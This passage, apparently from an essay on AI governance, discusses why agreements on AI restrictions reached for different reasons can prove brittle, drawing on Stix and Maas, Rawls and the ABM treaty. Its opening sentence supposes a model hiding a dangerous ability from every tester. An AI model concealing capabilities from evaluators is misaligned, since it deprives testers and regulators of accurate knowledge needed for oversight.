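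None of this would help if a dangerous ability appeared suddenly, or if a model hid it from every tester. Someone who expects either should want restrictions before any trigger is met, and will have to defend them on other grounds.

### Whether such agreements last

An agreement that rests on different reasons can fail when one of those reasons no longer holds. If better defences cut the value of preventing cyberattacks from 0.5 units to 0.1, the minister's limit falls from 0.538 to 0.138, and the minister no longer has reason to keep a rule that costs 0.25 units. Stix and Maas call such agreements potentially brittle because nobody has worked out when they would break down. They also see these agreements as stopgaps. People who settle too early may stop the discussion that would have led them to a better policy.

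Rawls had a similar worry about religious peace. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century tolerated each other only because neither could win, and each would have imposed its faith if it had grown strong enough. But he also thought people who began with a truce could come to value it for itself after living under it.

Shared rules about AI could change people's reasons in a similar way, because incident reports and tests produce evidence that both sides can use. To prepare for a change of mind, each party could state publicly why it accepts the rule, so that the others know what would lead it to withdraw, and the parties could set a date to review the rule before anyone leaves. Even full agreement on reasons would not guarantee that a rule lasts. The United States withdrew in 2002 from the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which Stix and Maas credit to a community of experts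 who had reached a high level of consensus and persuaded officials in Washington.
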